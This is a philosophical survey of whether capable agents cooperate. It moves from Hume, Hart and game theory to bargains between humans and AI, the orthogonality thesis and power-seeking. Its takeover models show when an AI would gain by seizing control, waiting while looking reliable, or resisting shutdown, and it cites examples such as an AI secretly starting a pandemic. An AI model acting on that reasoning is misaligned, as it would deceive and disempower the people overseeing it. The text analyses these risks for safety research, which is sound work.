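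| Condition | Hume's case where it fails | Hart's case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rough equality of power | Rational creatures too weak to resist us | People immensely stronger than others, who need less rest |
| Vulnerability to attack | The same weak creatures, who could never hurt us | Animals whose shells make them nearly immune to their own kind |
| Limited altruism | Perfect kindness, or perfect greed and malice | Angels, who need no rules, and devils, who would keep none |
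| Moderate scarcity | A golden age of plenty, or a shipwreck or famine | Creatures that live on air, as plants do |
| Need for others | Beings who can each survive and reproduce alone | None, though Hart says the division of labour makes promises necessary |

Hart's fifth fact is that people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see the benefits of the rules, but some will give in to temptation, so a society needs punishments to keep those who obey willingly from losing out to those who don't.

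Equality of power matters more than anything else on these lists. Hart notes that even the strongest person must sleep at times, and that no individual can dominate the rest for long without help. This gives everybody a reason to accept mutual restraint. It also makes punishment possible, because the people who support the rules can normally overpower those who break them. He thinks that if some people were vastly stronger, the weak would have to submit "on the best terms they could make" and live under the protection of the strong. Several strongmen might each gather a group of dependants, fight one another from time to time, and agree on rules for matters not worth fighting over. Hart adds that relations between powerful and weak states have long looked rather like this.

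Hume considers a more extreme inequality, in which creatures who live among us can reason but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing without our permission, and would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and connects it with the rough equality of power that Hume thinks justice requires. *Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures can still obey, give up possessions and resent their position. But they take no part in making the conventions that create rights and duties, and those conventions don't protect them.

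The creatures are left with our compassion, and Hume's own examples suggest that they shouldn't rely on it. He says people are in this position towards animals, and that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to think the same was true there. He says they then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice, so compassion failed at about the same time as the need to bargain disappeared. Hume's account of women is more hopeful. He says men acting together have the force to keep women in subjection, but women can commonly break up the men's alliance from within because its members don't all want the same thing. Divisions among the strong can therefore protect the weak, even if the weak have no strength of their own.

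Hume also argues that the scope of justice can widen. Rules that begin within a family extend to a society once several families unite, and then across societies once those societies start to deal with one another for mutual advantage. But the rules extend only as far as they are useful, so their scope could presumably shrink again if the dealings stopped being worthwhile.

Hart adds that rough equality among the members of one group doesn't protect people outside it. To survive, a society has to offer mutual restraint to some of its members, but it needn't offer it to all. In slave-owning societies, the owners could carefully respect one another's interests while treating the slaves as objects. The survival of such a society depends on whether enough people accept the rules voluntarily and are organised well enough to hold down the others.

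### How repetition can sustain a bargain

Hume and Hart explain why people would want rules of justice, but the prisoner's dilemma seems to show that selfish agents couldn't keep them. In the dilemma, a trader dealing with an honest stranger gets 5 points if she cheats and 3 if she doesn't. Her regular customers, however, can respond next week to what she does today.

Suppose a regular customer never forgives. He pays in good coin until the trader first gives short weight, and from then on he pays in forged coin every week. She knows this. Her *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives to next week's payoff relative to this week's. If she is honest every week, her payoffs are worth

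*3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)*

If she cheats today, she gets 5 now. After that she can't do better than the 1 point a week that both get when both defect, so cheating is worth

*5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)*

Honesty is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

*δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5*

The numerator of the fraction is what a trader gains this week by cheating. The denominator is the difference between her payoff from cheating an honest partner and her payoff when both cheat. If her discount factor is 0.9, she values lasting honesty at 30 points and cheating at 14, so she stays honest. If it is 0.2, the values are 3.75 and 5.25, so she cheats.

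The customer's threat is credible because once each expects the other to defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Neither has to care about the other for cooperation to work. This is the most precise version of the argument that clever agents will cooperate, and in it cooperation depends mostly on patience. Intelligence helps only if it makes an agent more patient or better at predicting what its partner will do.

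The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the two parties will meet again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as an explanation of why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities. If the parties know which round will be the last, the standard argument is that they will never cooperate. They will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. In long games, real people usually cooperate until near the end, which suggests that they have less confidence in everyone's rationality than the argument requires.

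The formula also assumes that the customer always notices short weight. Suppose he notices a particular act of cheating only with probability *q*. By cheating once, the trader gains 2 points today, and with probability *q* she loses 2 points in every later week. Honesty then requires

*δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)*

If *q* is 1, this gives 0.5 as before. If *q* is 0.1, she needs a discount factor of about 0.91. This is why the sensible knave cheats when *q* is low. The better he is at finding or creating such occasions, the more patient he would have to be to stay honest.

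### The many bargains that repetition allows

Patience makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If the trader and her customer both defect every week, neither can gain by changing course alone, however patient they are. The *folk theorem* in game theory generalises this. In a repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than they could guarantee themselves without the other's help. In this prisoner's dilemma, each can guarantee 1 point a round by always defecting, so they can sustain any pattern that gives both an average of more than 1. They do this by following the pattern and defecting forever if the other departs from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is therefore an equilibrium for any proportion of mutual cooperation between none and all.

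Many of these patterns are unfair. Suppose the trader gives full weight one week and short weight the next, while the customer pays in good coin every week. She averages 4 points a week and he averages 1.5. He knows she gives short weight, but he puts up with it because if he pays in forged coin, the arrangement collapses and he gets 1 point a week. With the usual payoffs, this arrangement is stable if both have a discount factor of at least 0.85.

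How bad a deal someone will accept therefore depends on how badly they would do without one. If the trader had the only flour in the district and the customer would go hungry without her, he would accept much less than 1.5. This is Hart's point that the weak submit on the best terms they can get. The word "cooperation" can mislead here, because an observer who saw that the customer paid honestly every week and that the trader never quite drove him away might think the two had a good relationship.

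Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, even though all 63 entrants in the second had seen the results of the first, and its success encouraged a more optimistic view. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. Later work suggests that tit for tat's success depended more on Axelrod's set-up than it first appeared. In a close replication about twenty years after his book, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The winning program was designed to identify what sort of opponent it was facing and respond accordingly.

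William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can set a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does, by cooperating with the right probability after each outcome. For example, an *extortioner* can ensure that its average exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does. The partner then does best by cooperating every time. If the extortioner reciprocates in a fraction *f* of rounds, it averages 5 − 2*f* and the partner averages 3*f*. The three-to-one rule requires 4 − 2*f* = 3(3*f* − 1), so *f* is 7/11. The extortioner gets about 3.7 points a round and its partner about 1.9. Two extortioners who meet get only 1 each, because they can't both be three times as far above 1 as the other. So extortion works against partners who adapt and can't or won't hold out for better terms, but it does badly among equals.

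### Cooperating with one's own kind

David Gauthier tried to show that a rational agent would cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever is best for him at the time, so in a prisoner's dilemma he defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those she recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. Gauthier asks which disposition it would be better to have.

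If people could read one another's dispositions perfectly, a constrained maximiser would get 3 points with her own kind and 1 with others, whereas a straightforward maximiser would always get 1. Gauthier accepts that people are only *translucent*, meaning that others can often tell what they are like but sometimes get it wrong. The argument then depends on three quantities:

- *r*, the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
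- *c*, the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *e*, the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, and so lets him exploit her.

Everyone gets 1 point when there is mutual defection, which serves as the baseline. A constrained maximiser gains 2 points on it when she meets her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1 point when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 points when he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are:

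*Constrained: 1 + 2rc − (1 − r)e*

*Straightforward: 1 + 4re*

The constrained disposition pays better if 2*rc* − (1 − *r*)*e* > 4*re*. Rearranging this gives

*c/e > 3/2 + 1/(2r)*

So successful recognition has to be more common than exploitation by a margin that grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *c/e* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
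| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

If *c* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, for example, the ratio is 4, so being a constrained maximiser is advantageous only if more than 20% of the population are constrained maximisers. In a society that starts below that level, people have no reason to become constrained maximisers. If straightforward maximisers learn to disguise themselves well enough to raise *e* to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2, and constraint has no advantage even if everyone else is constrained. Greater capability could raise or lower *e*, since capable agents are presumably better both at disguising themselves and at seeing through disguises.

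Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the calculation by allowing for the chance that constrained maximisers exploit one another by accident, but he still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. He says it arguably applies only to one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. The formula does seem to have this limitation, because it treats *r* as fixed. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on all their choices, and people have to work out what the others will do before knowing whether constraint would benefit them.

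Another worry is that a disposition can be useful to have but irrational to act on. Once the other player has read your good intentions and cooperated, you still get 5 points for defecting and 3 for keeping your word. Gauthier thinks an action is rational if it follows from a disposition that was rational to adopt. His critics generally think it is rational to seem like a constrained maximiser and then defect. The dispute matters less to someone who designs agents and can fix their dispositions in advance, which is how the philosopher Peter Danielson approached the subject.

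Danielson wrote agents as programs that could read each other's code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program based on constrained maximisation did well against many others, but a rival strategy that he called reciprocal cooperation did as well in most pairings and better in one. This strategy cooperates only with agents that would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. When it meets an agent that cooperates unconditionally, it defects and scores 5 points, whereas the constrained maximiser cooperates and scores 3. So the more profitable strategy cooperates only with agents that would retaliate. The payoffs give constrained maximisers no reason to treat agents that wouldn't retaliate decently, although a defender of Gauthier could say that they at least do so.

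### When one side can remove the other

In the repeated game, the worst that can happen after someone cheats is that both players defect from then on, and the victim is still there to retaliate. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes dilemmas with what he calls a *foul-dealer*, who can make the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his main example, everyone would be better off if all disarmed, but one person who secretly kept his weapons could subjugate the rest.

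A small example shows how much this changes. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose an agent gets 3 points a round as long as it cooperates with its partner. It can instead try to remove the partner for good. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent then gets 5 points in every round from now on. If it fails, the agent gets nothing from now on. Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and an attempted takeover is worth 5*p*/(1 − δ). The factor 1/(1 − δ) appears in both, so it cancels out, and the takeover pays if

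*p > 3/5 = 0.6*

This is true whatever the agent's discount factor. Patience sustained cooperation in the repeated game because cheating brought gains at once and losses later. Here the gains from winning last as long as the gains from cooperating would have, so patience makes no difference.

Patience can even favour takeover. Suppose an attempt also takes 10 points from the agent once, whether it wins or loses, because it has to prepare or because fighting destroys things. The attempt is then worthwhile if 5*p*/(1 − δ) − 10 > 3/(1 − δ). With *p* = 0.8 this becomes 1/(1 − δ) > 10, so the discount factor must exceed 0.9. A patient agent would accept the initial loss for the sake of later gains, while an impatient one would rather have its 3 points now.

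A patient agent may also have reason to wait before attacking. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no one-off cost, if *p* is currently 0.7, attacking now is worth 70 points and cooperating forever is worth 60. But if the agent expects *p* to reach 0.95 in ten rounds, it can get about 81 by cooperating until then and attacking afterwards. During those ten rounds it looks like a reliable partner. If its partner can foresee the attack, the partner has a reason to strike first while it still has a chance, even though both might have preferred a lasting peace.

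The result changes if the agent needs its partner for something it can't get otherwise, so that even a successful takeover would yield less than 3 points a round. Then a takeover is never worthwhile, whatever the odds and however patient the agent is. The bargain is safest where the stronger side needs the weaker one alive and willing. A bargain that rests on fear of losing a fight holds only while the stronger side's chance of winning is low enough. Hobbes used both kinds of reason in his reply to the Foole, who needed allies and couldn't expect to win.

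### Bargains between humans and AI systems

Carl Shulman applied this sort of reasoning to AI in 2010, in *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks*. An AI system whose goals conflict with ours would compare what it could expect from cooperating with humans with what it could expect from trying to seize control. A system that would probably fail to seize control has reason to cooperate even if it cares nothing for us. This is reassuring about weak systems, but it implies that we can infer little from their good behaviour about what they would do if they were stronger.

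Whether an AI system would gain by attempting a takeover depends as much on the value of success as on the odds. A system that wanted something modest, which human society could easily provide, would gain little by taking over. But if it could always use more resources, a successful takeover might be worth thousands of times as much to it as cooperation. If winning in the example paid 3,000 points a round instead of 5, any chance of success above one in a thousand would be enough. A system that gained less from each extra resource would need better odds, so what people would have to offer to satisfy it depends on goals that they may not know.

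In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems with different goals currently face something like a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch off or retrain a system whenever they dislike its goals, so the system has a reason to disempower them first, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose changing these payoffs by law, giving suitable AI systems rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for harms. The two sides could then make many small exchanges that benefit both, and each would lose future exchanges if it attacked.

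The takeover example suggests that rights could help a good deal. If they raised the payoff from cooperating from 3 to 4 points a round, a takeover would be worthwhile only if its probability of success were above 0.8, instead of 0.6. The greater benefit may come from making cooperation last. Suppose there is a 10% chance after each round that people shut down a cooperative AI system, and the system otherwise has a discount factor of 0.95. Cooperation is then worth only 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 21 points, while a takeover that ended the threat of shutdown would be worth 100*p*. The system would have reason to rebel if its chance of success were above about 0.21. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, likewise say that desires for power and self-preservation are more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroy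 AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett puts more weight on institutions in general. He argues that humans have different goals too, and mostly live in peace because laws and norms make theft and fraud bad strategies. If an AI system had roughly human abilities and could own property, he argues, it would do better by buying and making paperclips lawfully than by stealing them, even if paperclips were all it wanted, because prison or deactivation would end its paperclip production. Barnett accepts that this wouldn't work for a system that wanted to steal for the sake of stealing, but he thinks such goals are rare. He also thinks that most human norms about property and contracts come from cultural evolution, in which people tried various ways of dealing with one another, kept what worked, and later came to value the rules.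 Artificial agents facing similar problems might do the same.

His critics reply that people usually don't calculate like this. Nearly all humans want to fit in, so they seldom search for clever ways to harm others, and laws only have to deal with the few who do. An agent without that desire would routinely look for cases where harming others would benefit it, as Hume's knave does. For example, an AI system that would profit from the aftermath of a pandemic might secretly start one if it judged the chance of getting caught to be low enough. Barnett answers that when people begin to benefit from cheating, societies change the rules until they no longer do. That is a reasonable answer for cheating on exams, which a school can discover and correct, but it is less convincing for harms that are too large to recover from.

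The most serious objection is that the bargain fails once one side is much stronger. Cappelen and colleagues raise it in response to Rory Svarc's point that states often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. They reply that peace between states relies on deterrence, which requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power, and that it is unclear how humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that over the thousands of years they are considering, even states run a serious risk of destroying everyone. Rights alone don't solve this, because in the takeover example, once *p* is close to 1, no payment below 5 points a round would prevent an attack, and the AI system could also overthrow the courts that would enforce its contracts.

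War is wasteful, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, but power determines its terms. Suppose cooperation produces 6 points a round, which people and an AI system split equally. If the AI system has an 80% chance of winning 5 points a round by fighting, it can expect 4, and people can keep the peace by giving up one of their 3 points. At a 100% chance, they would have to give up two. With a large enough advantage, a negotiated settlement becomes hard to distinguish from extortion. Even such a deal could fail. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states go to war because something prevents them from finding a deal or sticking to it, and the AI system can't easily promise not to ask for more when it is stronger.

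Barnett replies that as humans become weaker, harming them gets easier but also less useful, because they are less of an obstacle. Modern states, for example, have little reason to attack the few remaining hunter-gatherers. He adds that AI systems might develop norms that protect weaker agents. Today's systems will be weak compared with later ones, so they may want protection themselves, much as people support norms against harming the old because they expect to grow old. He also argues that humans, unlike wild animals, can talk, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities.

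The comparison with hunter-gatherers isn't very comforting, since Hume's remarks about the Europeans in America concern the same sort of inequality. Settlers could want people's land without seeing them as a threat. The argument about norms is better, because it gives even selfish AI systems a reason to protect the weak. It works if they expect to become weak, can't protect themselves another way, and settle on a norm that covers humans. They could agree to protect older AI systems but not humans, as Hart's slave-owners protected one another but not the slaves.

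Having many AI systems of similar strength could also help humans if some of them shared our goals. Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model. Suppose each powerful AI system has a 50% chance of being *aligned*, meaning its goals fit with human ones. With only one such system, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. With many, about half will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned half should end up with about half the resources and humanity should survive. Most people would prefer a secure half of the resources to an even chance of getting all or none of them.

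They then list ways this could fail. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, and it might be easy for misaligned systems to destroy humanity even while aligned ones existed. Making a system aligned could also make it less capable, which would leave the aligned systems in a weaker bargaining position.

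## The case that capability leaves goals open

A theory of bargaining takes the parties' goals as given and describes what they would agree to. The third position, which is about the goals themselves, holds that greater capability does little to determine what an agent wants, so a very capable agent could want almost anything, including things that would be disastrous for people.

### The orthogonality thesis

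The best-known version of this view is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist.

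Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, but not wisdom. This is close to what makes an agent capable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his argument only requires that such a man could be an excellent planner. Similarly, he allows that any fully rational being might see what is right and feel moved to do it, but says a powerful planner could lack whatever faculty that takes.

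The thesis that capability leaves goals open has a few exceptions. An agent that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. These exceptions don't support the view that intelligence makes agents kind.

Bostrom thinks people resist the thesis because they project human motives onto machines. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find the same things attractive as a human does. An alien from a social species would also have evolved, so it might share some of our social motives, such as loyalty to its group and resentment of free riders. An AI system needn't have any of them. If human kindness came from our particular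 evolutionary history, a machine with a different history could be a superb planner and have no kindness.

Bostrom also claims that it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but it is less obvious today because developers start from systems that have learned to predict human writing. Bostrom allowed that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Learning from human text might be a weaker form of inheritance.

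### What the thesis allows

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with capable agents being cooperative. An AI system that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might cooperate strategically, trading with people, keeping its promises and helping its neighbours for as long as this got it more digits. But Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if its situation changed and it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate.

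Even if every capable agent cooperated for strategic reasons, the thesis could still be true, because agents with very different final goals may all have reason to cooperate in the same circumstances. Shopkeepers with very different ambitions, for example, all have reason to give correct change. Evidence that capable agents keep norms even when they would gain by breaking them, or that they care about others for their own sake, would be more relevant. It still wouldn't refute the thesis, which is about which agents are possible. But if the evidence covered agents from many different origins, it would make the possibility of capable agents that do neither less worrying.

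### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong gives the most detailed defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues for this first in theory, then for AI at the human level, and finally for superintelligence.

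AIXI is an idealised design for an agent that would maximise whatever reward signal someone gave it. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it. But if such an agent had some goal *G*, it could presumably design a practical machine that pursued *G* efficiently. Anyone who denies that such a machine could exist must also think that a human society would fail to build one, even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to succeed.

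For human-level AI, Armstrong points out that humans already have an enormous range of goals and will work hard at almost anything if paid or threatened. An employee may put great effort into selling a product he cares nothing about. An engineer could copy this arrangement inside one program, with a simple part that measures progress towards *G* and gives out rewards, and a clever part that acts to get the rewards. The program as a whole would then pursue *G*.

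His argument about superintelligence uses an *oracle*, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. If you attached an oracle to a human-level agent with goal *G*, the agent could ask about each of its options and choose the one that best served *G*. Together they would be a superintelligence with goal *G*. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be odd if this ability worked only for agents with nice goals.

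This is a good argument that uncooperative superintelligence is possible, but few people disputed that. Railton and Hall, for example, make predictions about what capable machines will usually be like. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that Armstrong argues only against the claim that all superintelligences of human design would have one of a small set of goals, which is a stronger claim than his opponents need. The post also notes that "orthogonality" may mean either that few pairings of high intelligence and motive are impossible or that all such pairings are about equally likely. Armstrong's arguments support the first claim but give little reason to believe the second.

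Armstrong seems to accept this limit. He says that the first advanced AI systems will come from particular teams using particular methods, and that the thesis is mainly a warning to those teams that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

### Dung's reply to Railton

Dung takes on Railton's more modest claim, that superintelligent systems would become moral by default because ethical responsiveness and general ability grow together.

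Dung replies that an agent can judge what is right without having any motive to do it. He grants that a superintelligence would be better than any human at working out what it ought to do, and would write excellent ethics papers. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning. If the system's only final goal is to make paperclips, discovering that it ought to stop gives it no motive to stop.

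Dung says that the system could then change its goal but would normally have no motive to. It would judge any change by whether it served its current goal, and an agent that wants to make paperclips will usually make fewer if it stops wanting them. There are exceptions, such as when changing its goals would win other agents' trust, but they don't generally favour morality.

An obvious objection is that people do reconsider their deepest goals. Dung answers first that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because people on hunger strike seem to care about something more than food, and it is hard to believe that their cause is a means to eating. His second answer is that the final goals of many AI systems come from a process independent of their intelligence, which may not be true of humans.

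Dung concludes that undermining the thesis requires showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks Railton doesn't try to show this. That seems a little unfair, since Railton argues that an infant has to start with default trust to learn at all. But trust is a way of treating people, not a final goal. Dung's requirement also seems too strict. If learning to understand other people reliably caused agents to care about them, capable agents would tend to be kind even if the caring wasn't necessary for the learning.

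### What reinforcement learning shows

Dung cites reinforcement learning as evidence that goals and abilities are independent in AI. In this method, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward under a rule set by its designers, and gradually learns to get more reward. Designers can use almost any rule that doesn't give rewards too rarely, and the system can become excellent at whatever the rule rewards. If the rule is a bad one, the system may become excellent at something pointless, and its skill won't correct the goal. For example, systems that learn to play video games can be superhumanly skilled, yet they often find a way to collect points without playing the game properly, such as by moving in circles forever.

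Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward rule. If only some rules would work, great capability would limit which goals a system could have, at least indirectly. He also says it isn't clear how far his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, partly because it is harder to say what counts as the final goal of a system that learns in another way.

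Dung says in a note that his argument also applies to commercial language models, because developers train them with reinforcement learning based on human feedback. But the argument fits them less well than it fits systems that play video games. In a game-playing system, the reward shapes the skill and the goal together. A language model acquires much of its skill before the rewards begin, by learning to predict human text, which is full of people who have motives, keep promises and make excuses. The rewards then adjust a system that may already have some human-like dispositions.

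Systems trained on human text could support either side. If developers can train one such system towards kind goals or cruel ones with no loss of ability, that would show even more clearly than games do that goals are independent of abilities. If the human-like dispositions are hard to remove, such systems would tend to have some goals and not others, and you couldn't predict which from the reward rule alone. Even then, the kindness would come from the text, not from capability, and a system that became equally capable without learning from people wouldn't start with those dispositions.

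### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think defenders of the orthogonality thesis use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The usual argument for danger combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. That premise seems to require *general intelligence*, the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality thesis seems to require only *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

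Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful if both premises are about general intelligence. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and stop, and a being with much greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. If both premises are instead about instrumental intelligence, they argue, it is unclear why the system would escape control. Chess programs already play far better than any human, but they contain no information about the world beyond the board.

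In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because all intelligence can serve some goal. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but its only standard for judging whether another goal is better is the goal it already holds. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip-maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was more worthwhile. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal all along had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

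Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They object that defenders of the thesis expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to realise that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström replies that the system can consider whether killing everyone is bad. But intelligence includes the ability to reject false claims, and if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the system may conclude that killing everyone isn't bad.

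Häggström's reply works well for an agent with one definite final goal. He admits that it is a bit circular, since the possibility of such stable goals is part of the theory he is defending. He also thinks one reason humans change their goals so readily is that they don't know clearly what they want. An AI system that learned from human writing might have similarly unclear goals, and reflection could then change them a good deal. The result would probably depend on the goals it started with. Häggström considers a similar possibility, in which reflection leads to one of a limited number of end points and the designer's job is to start the system close to a good one.

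Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the claim that a clever agent would protect its goals, which Dung and Häggström both use, is weaker than it looks. But goals that can drift may drift in any direction, so this isn't yet a reason to expect kindness.

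### Whether moral truth would motivate it

Another objection to the thesis comes from moral philosophy. Suppose *moral realism* is true, meaning that there are objective moral truths, and a superintelligence could discover them. Suppose a strong form of *moral internalism* is also true, meaning that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motive to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would know what was right and have some motive to do it. Häggström is sceptical of this combination of views, but he accepts that it would defeat most of his own argument. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer may accept both, since realists are more likely to reject internalism.

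Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict how anyone will behave. Internalists allow that there could be a professor of ethics who always gives the right answers and is never moved by them, but they say he isn't making genuine moral judgements when he uses the word "ought". They would say the same about a machine that told us killing was wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, and Dung says this "is not comforting". Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

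### Convergence on power

Although the orthogonality thesis leaves final goals open, Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of what capable agents will do. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain things are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

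The prediction that capable agents converge on cooperation has a rival that starts from the same kind of premise. Hall and Hutchins argue that nearly any agent will find cooperation useful, while Bostrom argues that nearly any agent will find resources useful, and that humans are both a potential threat to it and a source of matter. Armstrong lists both power and the ability to cooperate, but he mentions cooperation only with agents of similar ability. The predictions conflict when an agent could get what it wanted more easily by taking it than by trading for it.

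In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the argument for power-seeking works. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his projects, but he isn't going to try to make that much, because it would take time and he would probably fail. Likewise, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

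To test the thesis more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to ask which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The biases can also conflict because, as Gallow notes, keeping more choices open can leave more to chance. None of them clearly favours cooperation, because other people's freedom to do as they like leaves part of an agent's future to chance.

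Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires would be like a random draw, though he thinks it is fair to doubt this. A system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. If so, we can learn little from either the thesis or his criticism of it about systems whose training we know something about.

### How much power an agent would want

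Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, but Thorstad thinks the usual defences support only the weaker ones. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

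This shows that wanting power doesn't commit an agent to taking it by any means. But Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he has norms and concern for others, and according to the orthogonality thesis, a capable agent may have neither. His criticism is therefore most convincing if there is some other reason to think that AI systems will have such norms and concern.

Thorstad offers language models as such a reason, since they seem to understand human morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model understands what people mean by a request. But Dung's distinction applies again, because a model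 can know the right answer without being motivated to act on it.

Thorstad also criticises mathematical results that seem to show agents will seek power. The one he discusses most, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), works roughly by counting options. Suppose a very patient agent can either let people shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. If we know nothing about what it values, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 3/4 chance that it will avoid shutdown.

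Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, the same reasoning gives a 97% chance that the agent will go to Dreamland. If we believe this, we can make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, an agent would regard the 97 states as much the same and value them similarly. But then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do, in the shutdown case as well.

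### Agents close to absolute power

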